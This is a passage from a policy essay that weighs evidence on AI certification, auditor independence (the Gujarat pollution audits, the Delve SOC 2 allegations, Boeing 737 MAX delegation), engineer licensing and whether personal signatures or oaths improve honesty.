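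The standard still appears to require the right protections. In research that Pye Tait Consulting cites, the five controls would have countered 99 percent of a sample of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. A second study, of 20 small and medium-sized businesses, found that the controls fully dealt with 69 percent of the weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29 percent. The claims figures don't show how many organisations adopted the controls because of the certificate.

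If certified customers claim less, an insurer can charge them less without knowing whether certification reduced their claims or careful organisations were more likely to get certified. The government does need to know, because the answer affects which policy it should choose. If most certificate holders were already careful, persuading more careful organisations to apply will prevent few attacks, whereas requiring careless ones to get certified could prevent many. A small effect in a voluntary scheme therefore doesn't prove that a compulsory one would fail.

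St. James's Place, a British financial company, has tried something close to this. It required Cyber Essentials Plus of the more than 2,800 independent firms that sell its products, so careless firms could not opt out. In an interview with IASME, which runs the scheme for the government, St. James's Place's head of cyber security said that incidents had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

This is better evidence than the insurance claims, because the firms did not choose whether to take part. But there was no comparison group, and at the same time the company toured the country giving briefings, ran online and in-person training, and set up a website about the programme. Incidents could have fallen because staff learned to recognise fraudulent emails, which is not one of the five protections.

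The company could have separated these explanations by setting the deadlines at random. It could have trained all the firms at the same time but required half to get the certificate by spring and the other half a year later. The difference in incidents between the two groups during that year would then have measured the effect of certification.

A large buyer of AI could do the same at little extra cost. Suppose a government that buys hiring software from 60 suppliers decides to require ISO/IEC 42001 from all of them. It could pick 30 at random to be certified this year and give the other 30 until next year. It would send the same invented applications through all 60 tools before the first deadline and again before the second. If the first group's tools had become fairer than the second group's, the government would know that the requirement had improved them, and by how much. It would have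 to include suppliers that failed the audit or dropped out, because those that remained might have been fairer to begin with.

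## What happens when the developer chooses and pays the checker?

Auditors tell the truth more often when the companies they check neither choose nor pay them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where an experiment with pollution auditors cut false reports by about 80 percent, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer that wants the certificate hires its own certification body, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

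Suppose a certification body has 100 clients that each pay $20,000 a year, and ten of them don't meet the standard. If it refuses those ten, they can go to a more lenient rival, and it loses up to $200,000 a year. Some clients that do meet the standard may follow, because a lenient audit takes less of their staff's time. With this income at stake, even honest auditors may give a regular client the benefit of the doubt.

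### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

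Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the area, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For about half of these, picked at random, they changed four things:

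- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work with a small profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

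The other factories kept the old system of hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some readings there too. The auditors put 7 percent of these factories over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges put 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
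|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report a reading within the limit. The new system shrank that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent, though the table shows that some false reporting continued. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories they had been assigned to than at those that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

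### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, though they think those readings were genuine because the same factories had a record of violations.

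The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in emissions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in more than 70 percent of cases when emissions exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits of AI may likewise change little if nobody penalises a developer for a bad result.

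Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. These figures rest on rough assumptions about the harm pollution causes.

### Which changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, because 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The pollution that assigned auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonuses began. This timing suggests that the bonuses themselves had an effect, but the evidence is weaker because something else could have changed at the same time.

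In theory, the changes reinforce one another. Random assignment stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, but the factory can still offer a bribe. Higher pay gives an auditor no reason to do better work if nobody checks the work.

Repeat checks could make it unprofitable for an auditor to pass a client that ought to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor earns $15,000 by keeping such a client, and that being struck off by the regulator would lose it $1 million in future business. If the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10,000, so passing the client is profitable. If inspectors repeat a fifth of the auditor's work and catch every false result they come across, the expected loss rises to $200,000. This deterrent works only if the regulator would strike the auditor off.

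Gujarat left out the repeat checks when it adopted the reform. It began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees in 2015, but as of 2019 its officials were still reviewing audit reports instead of sending people to take new readings, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Under the permanent scheme, factories pay a fixed fee and software picks the auditor, as J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains. We can't tell from the experiment how well this version works, because it lacks the repeat checks, which may be important.

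India's national audit rules of 2025 also call for auditors to be assigned at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit. But Mongabay India (2025) notes that the rules leave payment to later guidelines, so they don't settle whether an auditor's income will depend on pleasing the client.

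Pollution is also easier to check twice than most of what AI auditors examine. A second team can check an auditor's finding that a ranking tool treats men and women alike by running the same applications through the same version of the tool and comparing the results. But an ISO/IEC 42001 audit involves more judgment, for example about whether a risk assessment was thorough enough. Honest auditors could disagree about that, and a bonus for agreement might lead them to give the safest answer.

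### SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

Many companies that buy software ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's security measures. The seller describes its systems, lists its security measures and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor is supposed to design its own tests, examine the evidence and write the conclusions. A Type II report also covers whether the measures worked over a period. SOC 2 is voluntary, and the seller pays for the audit.

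Delve is an American start-up that sells software for preparing these audits and puts customers in touch with auditors. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for a Delve customer alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and used audit firms that signed whatever they received (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The accusations drew on hundreds of draft reports from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public.

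DeepDelver found one clumsy sentence about security software in 493 draft SOC 2 reports, and other odd sentences in almost as many. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, described the finding more broadly, saying that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. The repeated sentences prove little by themselves, since honest companies also use templates.

Two of DeepDelver's other claims are more damaging, if true. DeepDelver says that all 259 Type II drafts gave the same results for the same tests, including a sentence with the same missing word, and that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its systems. Conclusions written that early can't have been based on tests of those systems. But the drafts can't show what the auditors did before signing the final versions.

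Delve denies the accusations. UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a university's summary of a TechCrunch article, reports the founders' claim that an attacker bought Delve's services under false pretences, took internal data and mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. The company still dropped some audit firms and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. Its chief executive admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Y Combinator, which had backed the company, cut ties with it.

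DeepDelver's accusations are not legal findings against Delve or the auditors. If they are true, Delve's customers could also face legal consequences. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. Although SOC 2 reports are voluntary, companies must still follow privacy law, and one that breaks the European Union's data protection rules can be fined up to 4 percent of its global revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

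Even if Delve did nothing wrong, its business model creates a stronger conflict of interest than the one in Gujarat. DeepDelver claims that over 99 percent of Delve's customers used two audit firms in the preceding six months. If one software company brings an auditor 200 clients a year, the auditor may risk all 200 fees by failing one of them.

The price could also have been a warning. DeepDelver says Delve cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour test by security experts. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits. Start-ups sometimes sell at a loss to win customers, so the low price doesn't prove fraud. But a buyer can compare the price of an audit with the cost of the work, much as the Gujarat researchers did. DeepDelver says its employer never got the test. Some buyers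 never looked at the report, but DeepDelver says its employer lost several deals when more careful buyers asked to see proof of its security measures.

### When the developer's staff act for the regulator

In aviation, the developer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American aircraft design, but the law lets it delegate the work. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, some Boeing employees judge on its behalf whether Boeing's designs meet its rules. The FAA meant to check the new and safety-critical parts itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

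The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The committee's staff found four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. In 2013, one of them agreed not to describe MCAS as a new function, a description that would have brought more scrutiny and more pilot training. Four such employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot called "catastrophic". The staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In 2016, another raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, both of which later contributed to the crashes,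 but did not tell the FAA.

Some of this was allowed, because the rules did not require the representatives to pass on everything they knew about safety. The representatives also had reasons to stay quiet. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39 percent of those who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's delegation figures come from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, and the survey is Boeing's own.

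The report also gives a reason to doubt that government inspectors would have solved the problem, since inspectors who are independent of a company can still have managers who are not. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

A Senate committee was already working on a bill when the report came out, as Good Morning America noted. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. The Act also requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them, but manufacturers still employ and pay these people.

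### The case for letting developers choose

Boeing's engineers know more about a new Boeing than anyone at the FAA, and the agency has too few staff to check everything itself. Regulators around the world delegate some checks for the same reasons, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. That record suggests delegation can work, although it also reflects better aircraft, training and air traffic control.

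Letting clients choose their auditors can also save time. Duflo and colleagues point out that financial auditors have to learn a client's books, so randomly assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. They suggest assigning auditors for longer periods. The same would apply to an AI auditor that has spent months learning how a developer trains and tests its models.

Reputation can also keep an auditor honest, because a certificate from a firm known to pass everyone is worth little to the client. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more, but false reporting was still widespread there. They doubt that reputation is enough even in markets with a few large firms. They cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed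 more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Other remedies have less evidence behind them than the Gujarat package. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, but it did restrict the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The restriction removes one source of pressure on auditors, though the company still pays for the audit. A public register of auditors, which California has considered for AI, could help buyers avoid the worst firms, but a developer could still pick the most lenient firm on the list.

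Assigning auditors at random should be feasible for hiring software, because many firms can test a tool that ranks applicants. Far fewer can test the most capable AI models, so a developer would soon be assigned the same auditor again. Assessors who work inside AI companies also depend on those companies for access. For these models, it may be more useful to pay auditors from a shared fund and have a second team repeat part of their work.

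## Would licensing the people who build AI make it safer?

A licence for AI engineers would probably make AI safer only if the law required a licensed person to approve particular systems and gave that person the power to stop a release. An optional licence would change little, judging by software engineering, where only 81 candidates took the national US licensing exam in its first five sittings. In other occupations, researchers have found that licensing raises prices more often than it improves the work.

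### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a state licence lets someone use the title "professional engineer" and put a seal on the drawings for structures such as bridges and dams. Candidates normally need an accredited four-year degree and four years' work under a licensed engineer. They must also pass two exams, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on their own field.

Knight and Leveson (2002) explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that only the person who authorises a design needs a licence, even if many others worked on it. That person accepts legal liability for the design. Most states' licences don't name a speciality, so engineers must judge whether they are competent to do a job. If they go beyond their competence, the state can fine them or take away their licence.

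The engineer who seals a design must also have been in "responsible charge" of it. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work, from conception to completion. An engineer who only reads the finished drawings does not qualify. Without this rule, a company could pay an engineer who had no part in the design to seal it.

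Most American engineers never need a licence, because nearly every state exempts those who work in industry. In 2001, about 40 percent of civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10 percent of electrical engineers. In *Industrial Exemptions*, NSPE calls for an end to these exemptions, arguing that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to put safety above everything else.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

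A gas accident in Massachusetts shows what requiring an engineer's seal might add. In September 2018, a crew working for Columbia Gas was replacing an old iron gas main with a plastic one. Devices called regulators kept the pressure low, using readings from sensing lines attached to the old main. When the crew disconnected that main, the pressure in it fell, so the regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into a network built for low pressure. The fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

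The crew had followed its instructions, which didn't include moving the sensing lines to the new main. The field engineer who drew up the plans had no licence and hadn't looked at the drawings that showed those lines. Massachusetts didn't require a licensed engineer to seal the plans because it exempted public utilities.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and concluded that a review by every relevant department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. But its report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), also gives reasons to doubt that the seal was the important part. Two licensed engineers had reviewed the project and signed off on it without sealing it, and neither noticed the missing step. The department that maintained the regulators took no part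 in the reviews. An employee who had emailed about moving the sensing lines signed all three reviews without objecting.

Supporters of the seal can reply that neither of the two licensed engineers was in responsible charge. If one had been, that engineer would have had to supervise the planning, with their licence at risk. That seems plausible to me, but we can't tell from the accident how much the seal would have added to a proper review. The NTSB also recommended pressure protection that no single mistake could disable, which would have kept the homes safe even with the faulty plans.

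Less than seven weeks after the NTSB recommended it, Massachusetts began requiring a professional engineer's stamp on gas plans that could pose a material risk to public safety. The state's utilities department did not finish the detailed rules until September 2021, according to ACEC/MA, an association of engineering companies. Columbia Gas's parent company now requires a stamp for complex projects but not for routine ones, because it said stamping every routine design would cause delays. The NTSB asked 34 other states to end their exemptions for gas projects. Accidents this serious are too rare for one state's record to show whether the stamp works.

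### The exam that hardly anyone took

Texas became the first state to license software engineers after its engineering board voted for it in June 1998. People with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the exams. Even so, only 44 people held a current licence with software as their speciality in May 2002, according to *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* by Bagert (2002), who had advised the board.

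In 2006 Texas began requiring every applicant for an engineering licence to pass a professional exam. Software engineers had to take one in another discipline until the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a software exam in 2013. Twelve people took it that April and six passed. Eighty-one candidates had taken it over five sittings when NCEES decided to drop it after April 2019.

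Interest had seemed higher when NCEES approved the exam. It cited a survey by the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, in which two-thirds of software engineers supported having one. But engineers could support an exam without being willing to spend months studying for it.

The likely explanation is that few software engineers had anything to gain from a licence, because their employers were mostly exempt and their customers didn't ask for a seal. NCEES's director of exam services said in NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession. Laplante (2014), who chaired the committee that wrote the exam, argued in *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* that only a very small percentage of software professionals would ever need a licence.

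Exemptions can't be the whole explanation, though, because many chemical engineers also work for exempt companies. In April 2017, 15 first-time candidates took the software exam and 317 took the chemical engineering exam, even though there are far fewer chemical engineers than programmers. A chemical engineer's degree covers much of the fundamentals exam, which includes thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, but many competent software engineers have never studied these subjects. Collins, an engineering dean writing for IEEE-USA, names this exam as one of the obstacles. Candidates also needed supervised experience, and there were few licensed software engineers to supervise them.

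Low demand for the software engineering licence shows that an optional, badly fitting licence will not spread on its own. An optional licence for AI engineers probably wouldn't spread either unless large customers insisted on it. We can't tell from the low demand whether a compulsory licence would make software safer, because no state required enough software engineers to have one for anyone to compare their work with that of unlicensed engineers.

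### What the two sides disagreed about

David Parnas, a prominent software researcher and licensed engineer in Canada, wanted software engineers to be licensed for the same reasons doctors are. He thought many software failures happened because programmers didn't know simple, well-accepted design principles, or knew them but lacked the discipline to apply them. Licensing could address both problems, because programmers would have to pass exams to get a licence and could lose it if they didn't apply the principles.

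The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, opposed licensing in 1999 as premature. It worried that the public would take a licence as a guarantee that the holder could produce reliable software, which nobody knew how to do consistently. An ACM task force on safety-critical software, chaired by Knight and Leveson, then unanimously rejected licensing under the existing system for engineers.

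Knight and Leveson objected, among other things, that the exemption for industry would cover nearly everyone who writes safety-critical software. This is true, but a legislature can remove an exemption, as Massachusetts did for gas. Their objections to the exam are harder to answer. There was no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and updating an exam typically took three years. After legal challenges from candidates, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which Knight and Leveson thought could not measure the skills that matter.

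Parnas largely agreed with his opponents about the missing body of knowledge. Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialised in software, but few had trained in computer science, and he thought many lacked essential knowledge. He wanted computer scientists to help define what a licensee should know, whereas the ACM thought the field was not ready. The gap in knowledge is probably wider for AI. Gas engineers know that a regulator needs a working sensing line, but researchers have no comparable list of steps that make a highly capable model safe.

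Knight and Leveson noted that US courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because they were not licensed. Licensing would expose them to such claims. Supporters of licensing could see this as its purpose, but Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would end up deciding what counts as good engineering. An engineer might then have to choose between the practice that is easiest to defend in court and the one that is safest for users.

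### Does licensing improve the work?

Kleiner's review covers occupations from dentists to florists and finds few clear benefits of licensing. An early study of dentistry found a benefit, but it disappeared once researchers accounted for more differences between patients and states. Tougher licensing of mortgage brokers did not reduce foreclosures. Some states require a doctor to supervise nurse practitioners for certain tasks, which is fairly close to professional sign-off. These restrictions raised the price of children's check-ups by 10 percent and had no effect on child mortality.

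There are exceptions. Stricter licensing of teachers was associated with higher test scores in wealthier school districts, but not in poorer ones. A study of estate agents found a benefit when it measured quality by consumer complaints, according to a table compiled by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing.

Customers seem to put limited weight on licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. Customers' choices depended more on a professional's reviews than on whether the website had verified a licence. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

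Customer reviews are a poor measure of safety, however, because a satisfied customer may still have dangerous wiring behind the wall. Many of these studies also compare strict licensing with looser licensing, so they can show that a harder exam adds little, but not that states could safely abolish the licence. And most measure everyday quality, whereas the case for licensing AI engineers rests partly on preventing rare disasters.

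An older experiment by the US Federal Trade Commission, which Kleiner describes, avoided some of these problems by planting faults in televisions. Researchers took the sets to repair shops in three cities and checked whether the shops used substandard parts. New Orleans licensed individual repairers, San Francisco licensed the shops, and Washington, DC, licensed neither. The researchers found this fraud in about half of the repairs in both New Orleans and Washington, but in only about 20 percent in San Francisco.

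Three cities are too few to prove that licensing the business works better, since repairers in San Francisco may have been more honest anyway. But the result makes sense if the owner decides which parts to buy. An AI company likewise decides how much time its engineers get for testing, and a licence that binds only the engineers doesn't cover that decision.

### Ethics codes and enforceable duties

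Supporters of licensing also hope that it will improve engineers' conduct, because licensees must follow a code of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the effect of a code without a licence. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked what they would do. They first told some participants to consider the ACM's code. NC State (2018), the researchers' university, reported that this made no significant difference to the answers.

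The participants were describing what they would do, and people may describe themselves as more ethical than they are. If most would have given the approved answer without the code, it could not have improved their answers much. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software research, reports that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. But that sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

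The experiment is good evidence that handing developers a document is unlikely to achieve much. It is weaker evidence against licensing, because nobody in it could lose the right to work. An engineer who might lose their career over a false statement has more reason to follow a code than someone who has only read it.

### Proposals for AI

In comments to the US standards agency in 2021, NSPE called for licensed engineers or other certified people to take part in AI development. Such a person would have authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods, according to NSPE's *AI Advances*. NSPE has since broadened its position and now wants everyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of an engineering licence.

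The 2021 version seems better to me because it gives one person the power to stop a dangerous project, while the broader version could require licences for thousands of people without that power. Knight and Leveson asked whether a software licence would have to cover testers, project managers and people who configure bought-in systems. With AI, the same question applies to people who collect and label data. NSPE also represents licensed engineers, who would gain work from either rule. Kleiner notes that professional associations have been behind most new licensing laws, and that these laws often exempt people already in the occupation.

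Neither version would necessarily cover the hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, since its harm is not obviously a matter of public safety. Formal authority may also not be enough. Boeing employees who approved designs on the aviation regulator's behalf had that authority, yet many reported undue pressure. A licence gives such people a reason to resist, since they could lose it by giving in, but an employer can still replace them with someone more compliant.

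Bryan Choi, a law professor, has proposed applying malpractice law to software developers. A court would ask whether a developer fell below what competent colleagues customarily do, so it wouldn't need to identify one correct method. That suits a field whose experts disagree, but it also permits bad practices that are common. If most makers of hiring tools test for bias carelessly, a maker that is equally careless meets the standard. For now, Choi would prefer strict liability for AI, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took care.

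Credentials for individuals already exist. The International Association of Privacy Professionals awards the AIGP for AI governance, and ISACA, an association for IT auditors, awards the AAIA for auditing AI. Neither is a licence, but both show an employer that someone has studied the subject and passed an exam, which is useful when hiring for a new kind of job. They don't show that the holder would have found the fault in the ranking tool. The television experiment suggests a cheap way to test this, by giving certified and uncertified auditors the same tool with a planted bias and counting how many in each group detect it.

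The UK government wants to make AI assurance, the work of checking and vouching for AI systems, a profession. Its September 2025 plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assurers need, and could lead to professional certification or registration. McNamara and colleagues' results give little reason to expect much from a voluntary code. The skills framework looks more useful, since it could supply some of the agreed knowledge that software licensing lacked, but better training would not have fixed Gujarat's pollution audits while the factories still hired the auditors.

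### Who signs when AI writes the code?

Responsible charge is hard to exercise when AI systems write most of a developer's code. If they produce 50,000 lines a week and a careful engineer can read 6,000, the company needs eight or nine licensed engineers just to read it all. Even that would not meet the current definition of responsible charge, because reviewing finished work doesn't count.

The definition lets an engineer answer for decisions made by others under the engineer's direction and control. State boards could decide that "others" includes AI systems. They would then have to define control for cases where the engineer can't follow every step the system takes. At a minimum, control should probably include setting the system's task, limiting what it can change, choosing the tests it must pass and being able to stop it.

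A reviewer reading the code would often miss the problem. The ranking tool could have flawless code and still mark women down because it learned from an employer's past decisions. Licensing therefore matters most for whoever controls the training data, the tests and the decision to release, even if that person writes no code.

That engineer could seal a narrow statement about a named version of the tool, for example that it ranked men and women equally on 10,000 pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's sex. If it turned out that nobody had run the test, a licensing board could discipline the engineer without working out which parts of the code a human wrote.

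## Does a personal signature make the signer more careful?

Signing a statement seems to do little by itself to make people more honest. A signature can also give a court or regulator a named person to punish, but this only works if somebody checks what the person signed. American executives have certified their companies' accounts since 2002, and the regulator has apparently brought only one case over a false certificate alone.

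An engineer about to sign a safety declaration for an AI system might remember an unfinished test and go back to it, either because it feels wrong to put their name to something untrue or because they fear a lawsuit. If conscience is enough, even a form that nobody reads will help, but if it takes fear, the form is useless without inspections and penalties.

### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known evidence that a signature appeals to the signer's conscience has been discredited. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. They reasoned that a reminder to be honest comes too late at the end of a form, because the person has already lied.

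In one experiment, 101 students solved puzzles and were paid according to the scores they reported on a mock tax form. Those who signed the form first claimed about one standard deviation less than those who signed it last. In another, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Customers who signed at the top reported driving an average of 26,098 miles since their previous reading, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom. People who drive more usually pay more for insurance, so the higher figure appeared to show that signing first made customers more honest. Governments around the world began to move the signature box to the top of their forms.

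*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 people, conducted by the five original researchers and two others. The researchers found no effect in any of them. One experiment repeated the puzzle test with 1,235 people, and the difference between the groups shrank to 0.04 standard deviations.

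They also noticed that, before the experiment began, the insurance customers who would sign at the bottom already had about 15,300 more miles on their cars than those who would sign at the top. That gap is six times the supposed effect, and chance would almost never produce it in groups so large. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious data in behavioural science, showed that the mileages were spread almost evenly up to 50,000, unlike those of real drivers. The journal retracted the paper that September. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* states that the insurance data were fabricated and raises similar concerns about the puzzle experiment.

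The failed replications tested whether it matters where on a form people sign. They provide little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues are careful to make no claim about that.

Research on honesty oaths addresses the question more directly. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no detectable benefit, and the experts who proposed and selected the oaths could not predict which would work best. An earlier set of experiments, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, found a much smaller average effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and in one of those experiments the oath made people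 less honest. Previous research had found no good evidence that oaths work outside the laboratory.

So a well-worded oath may reduce deliberate lying a little. But the players in these games knew the truth and only had to report it. An engineer who signs off an AI system is more likely to be mistaken than lying, and an oath does not help anyone think of a test they missed.

### Executives who certify the accounts

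Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after huge accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* explains that section 302 makes chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their companies' financial reports and vouch for the internal controls behind the figures. Section 906 requires another certificate, and signing it while knowing that the report is false is a crime. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful.

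That summer the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had already ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts, most of them by 14 August. If investors had learned anything new from this, share prices should have moved. Bruce Haslem and two other economists found no sign that certification had added credibility. Haslem said in Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

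Banks may have been an exception. *Stock market reaction to financial statement certification by bank holding company CEOs* found that shares in 42 banking groups rose by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percent on the day of certification, after adjusting for market movements. Outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans, so a chief executive's certification might be worth more there. But most of the gain came from banks that certified before the deadline. Choosing to sign early may signal confidence, much as education signals ability in Spence's model, and this signal disappears when everyone has to sign on the same schedule.

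Share prices can't show whether executives took more care over the accounts. Researchers have found that companies became less likely to just meet or narrowly beat forecasts of their quarterly profits, and such narrow results can be a sign that managers are adjusting the figures. Companies that had adjusted their profits most aggressively before the Act also improved afterwards, while those that had adjusted them least got worse. The certificates may have restrained the worst offenders, but unusually high and low figures also tend to move back towards the average on their own. Any improvement is hard to attribute to the signature, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and the scandals had made people nervous.

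Executives have faced little threat of SEC action over the certificates they sign. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, counted fewer than two dozen such actions from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. Most of the certification cases involved small companies, and the certification charge was usually added to a fraud case.

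According to the Steinbergs, the SEC has never brought a case for negligent certification alone, although the rule covers negligence, which is much easier to prove than fraud. Universal compliance is an unlikely explanation, because every fraud case over a company's annual report since 2002 involves a report that somebody certified, which gave the SEC plenty of opportunities. A law that made AI executives liable for careless safety statements could go unused in the same way.

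Criminal cases are even harder. Richard Scrushy, former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he denied knowing about the fraud, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported that observers expected prosecutors to bring fewer charges in future, so that the strongest would stand out. The head of a large AI company could similarly say that the safety team had never passed on the bad results, which might well be true, and a jury might believe it.

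### Auditors who put their names to their work

Rules for auditors allow a better test, because several countries introduced them at different times and in different forms. An audit report traditionally carries the accounting firm's name, but since 2009 the partner in charge of a British audit has had to sign the report personally.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the signature requirement, and with similar companies in the United States and the rest of Europe. In the first year, British accounts contained fewer unusual accruals, which are estimates, such as how many customers will eventually pay, that managers can stretch to improve reported profit. Companies also became less likely to report profits just above a target, and auditors qualified their reports more often, stating a reservation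 about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. Overall, the results suggest that audits became stricter.

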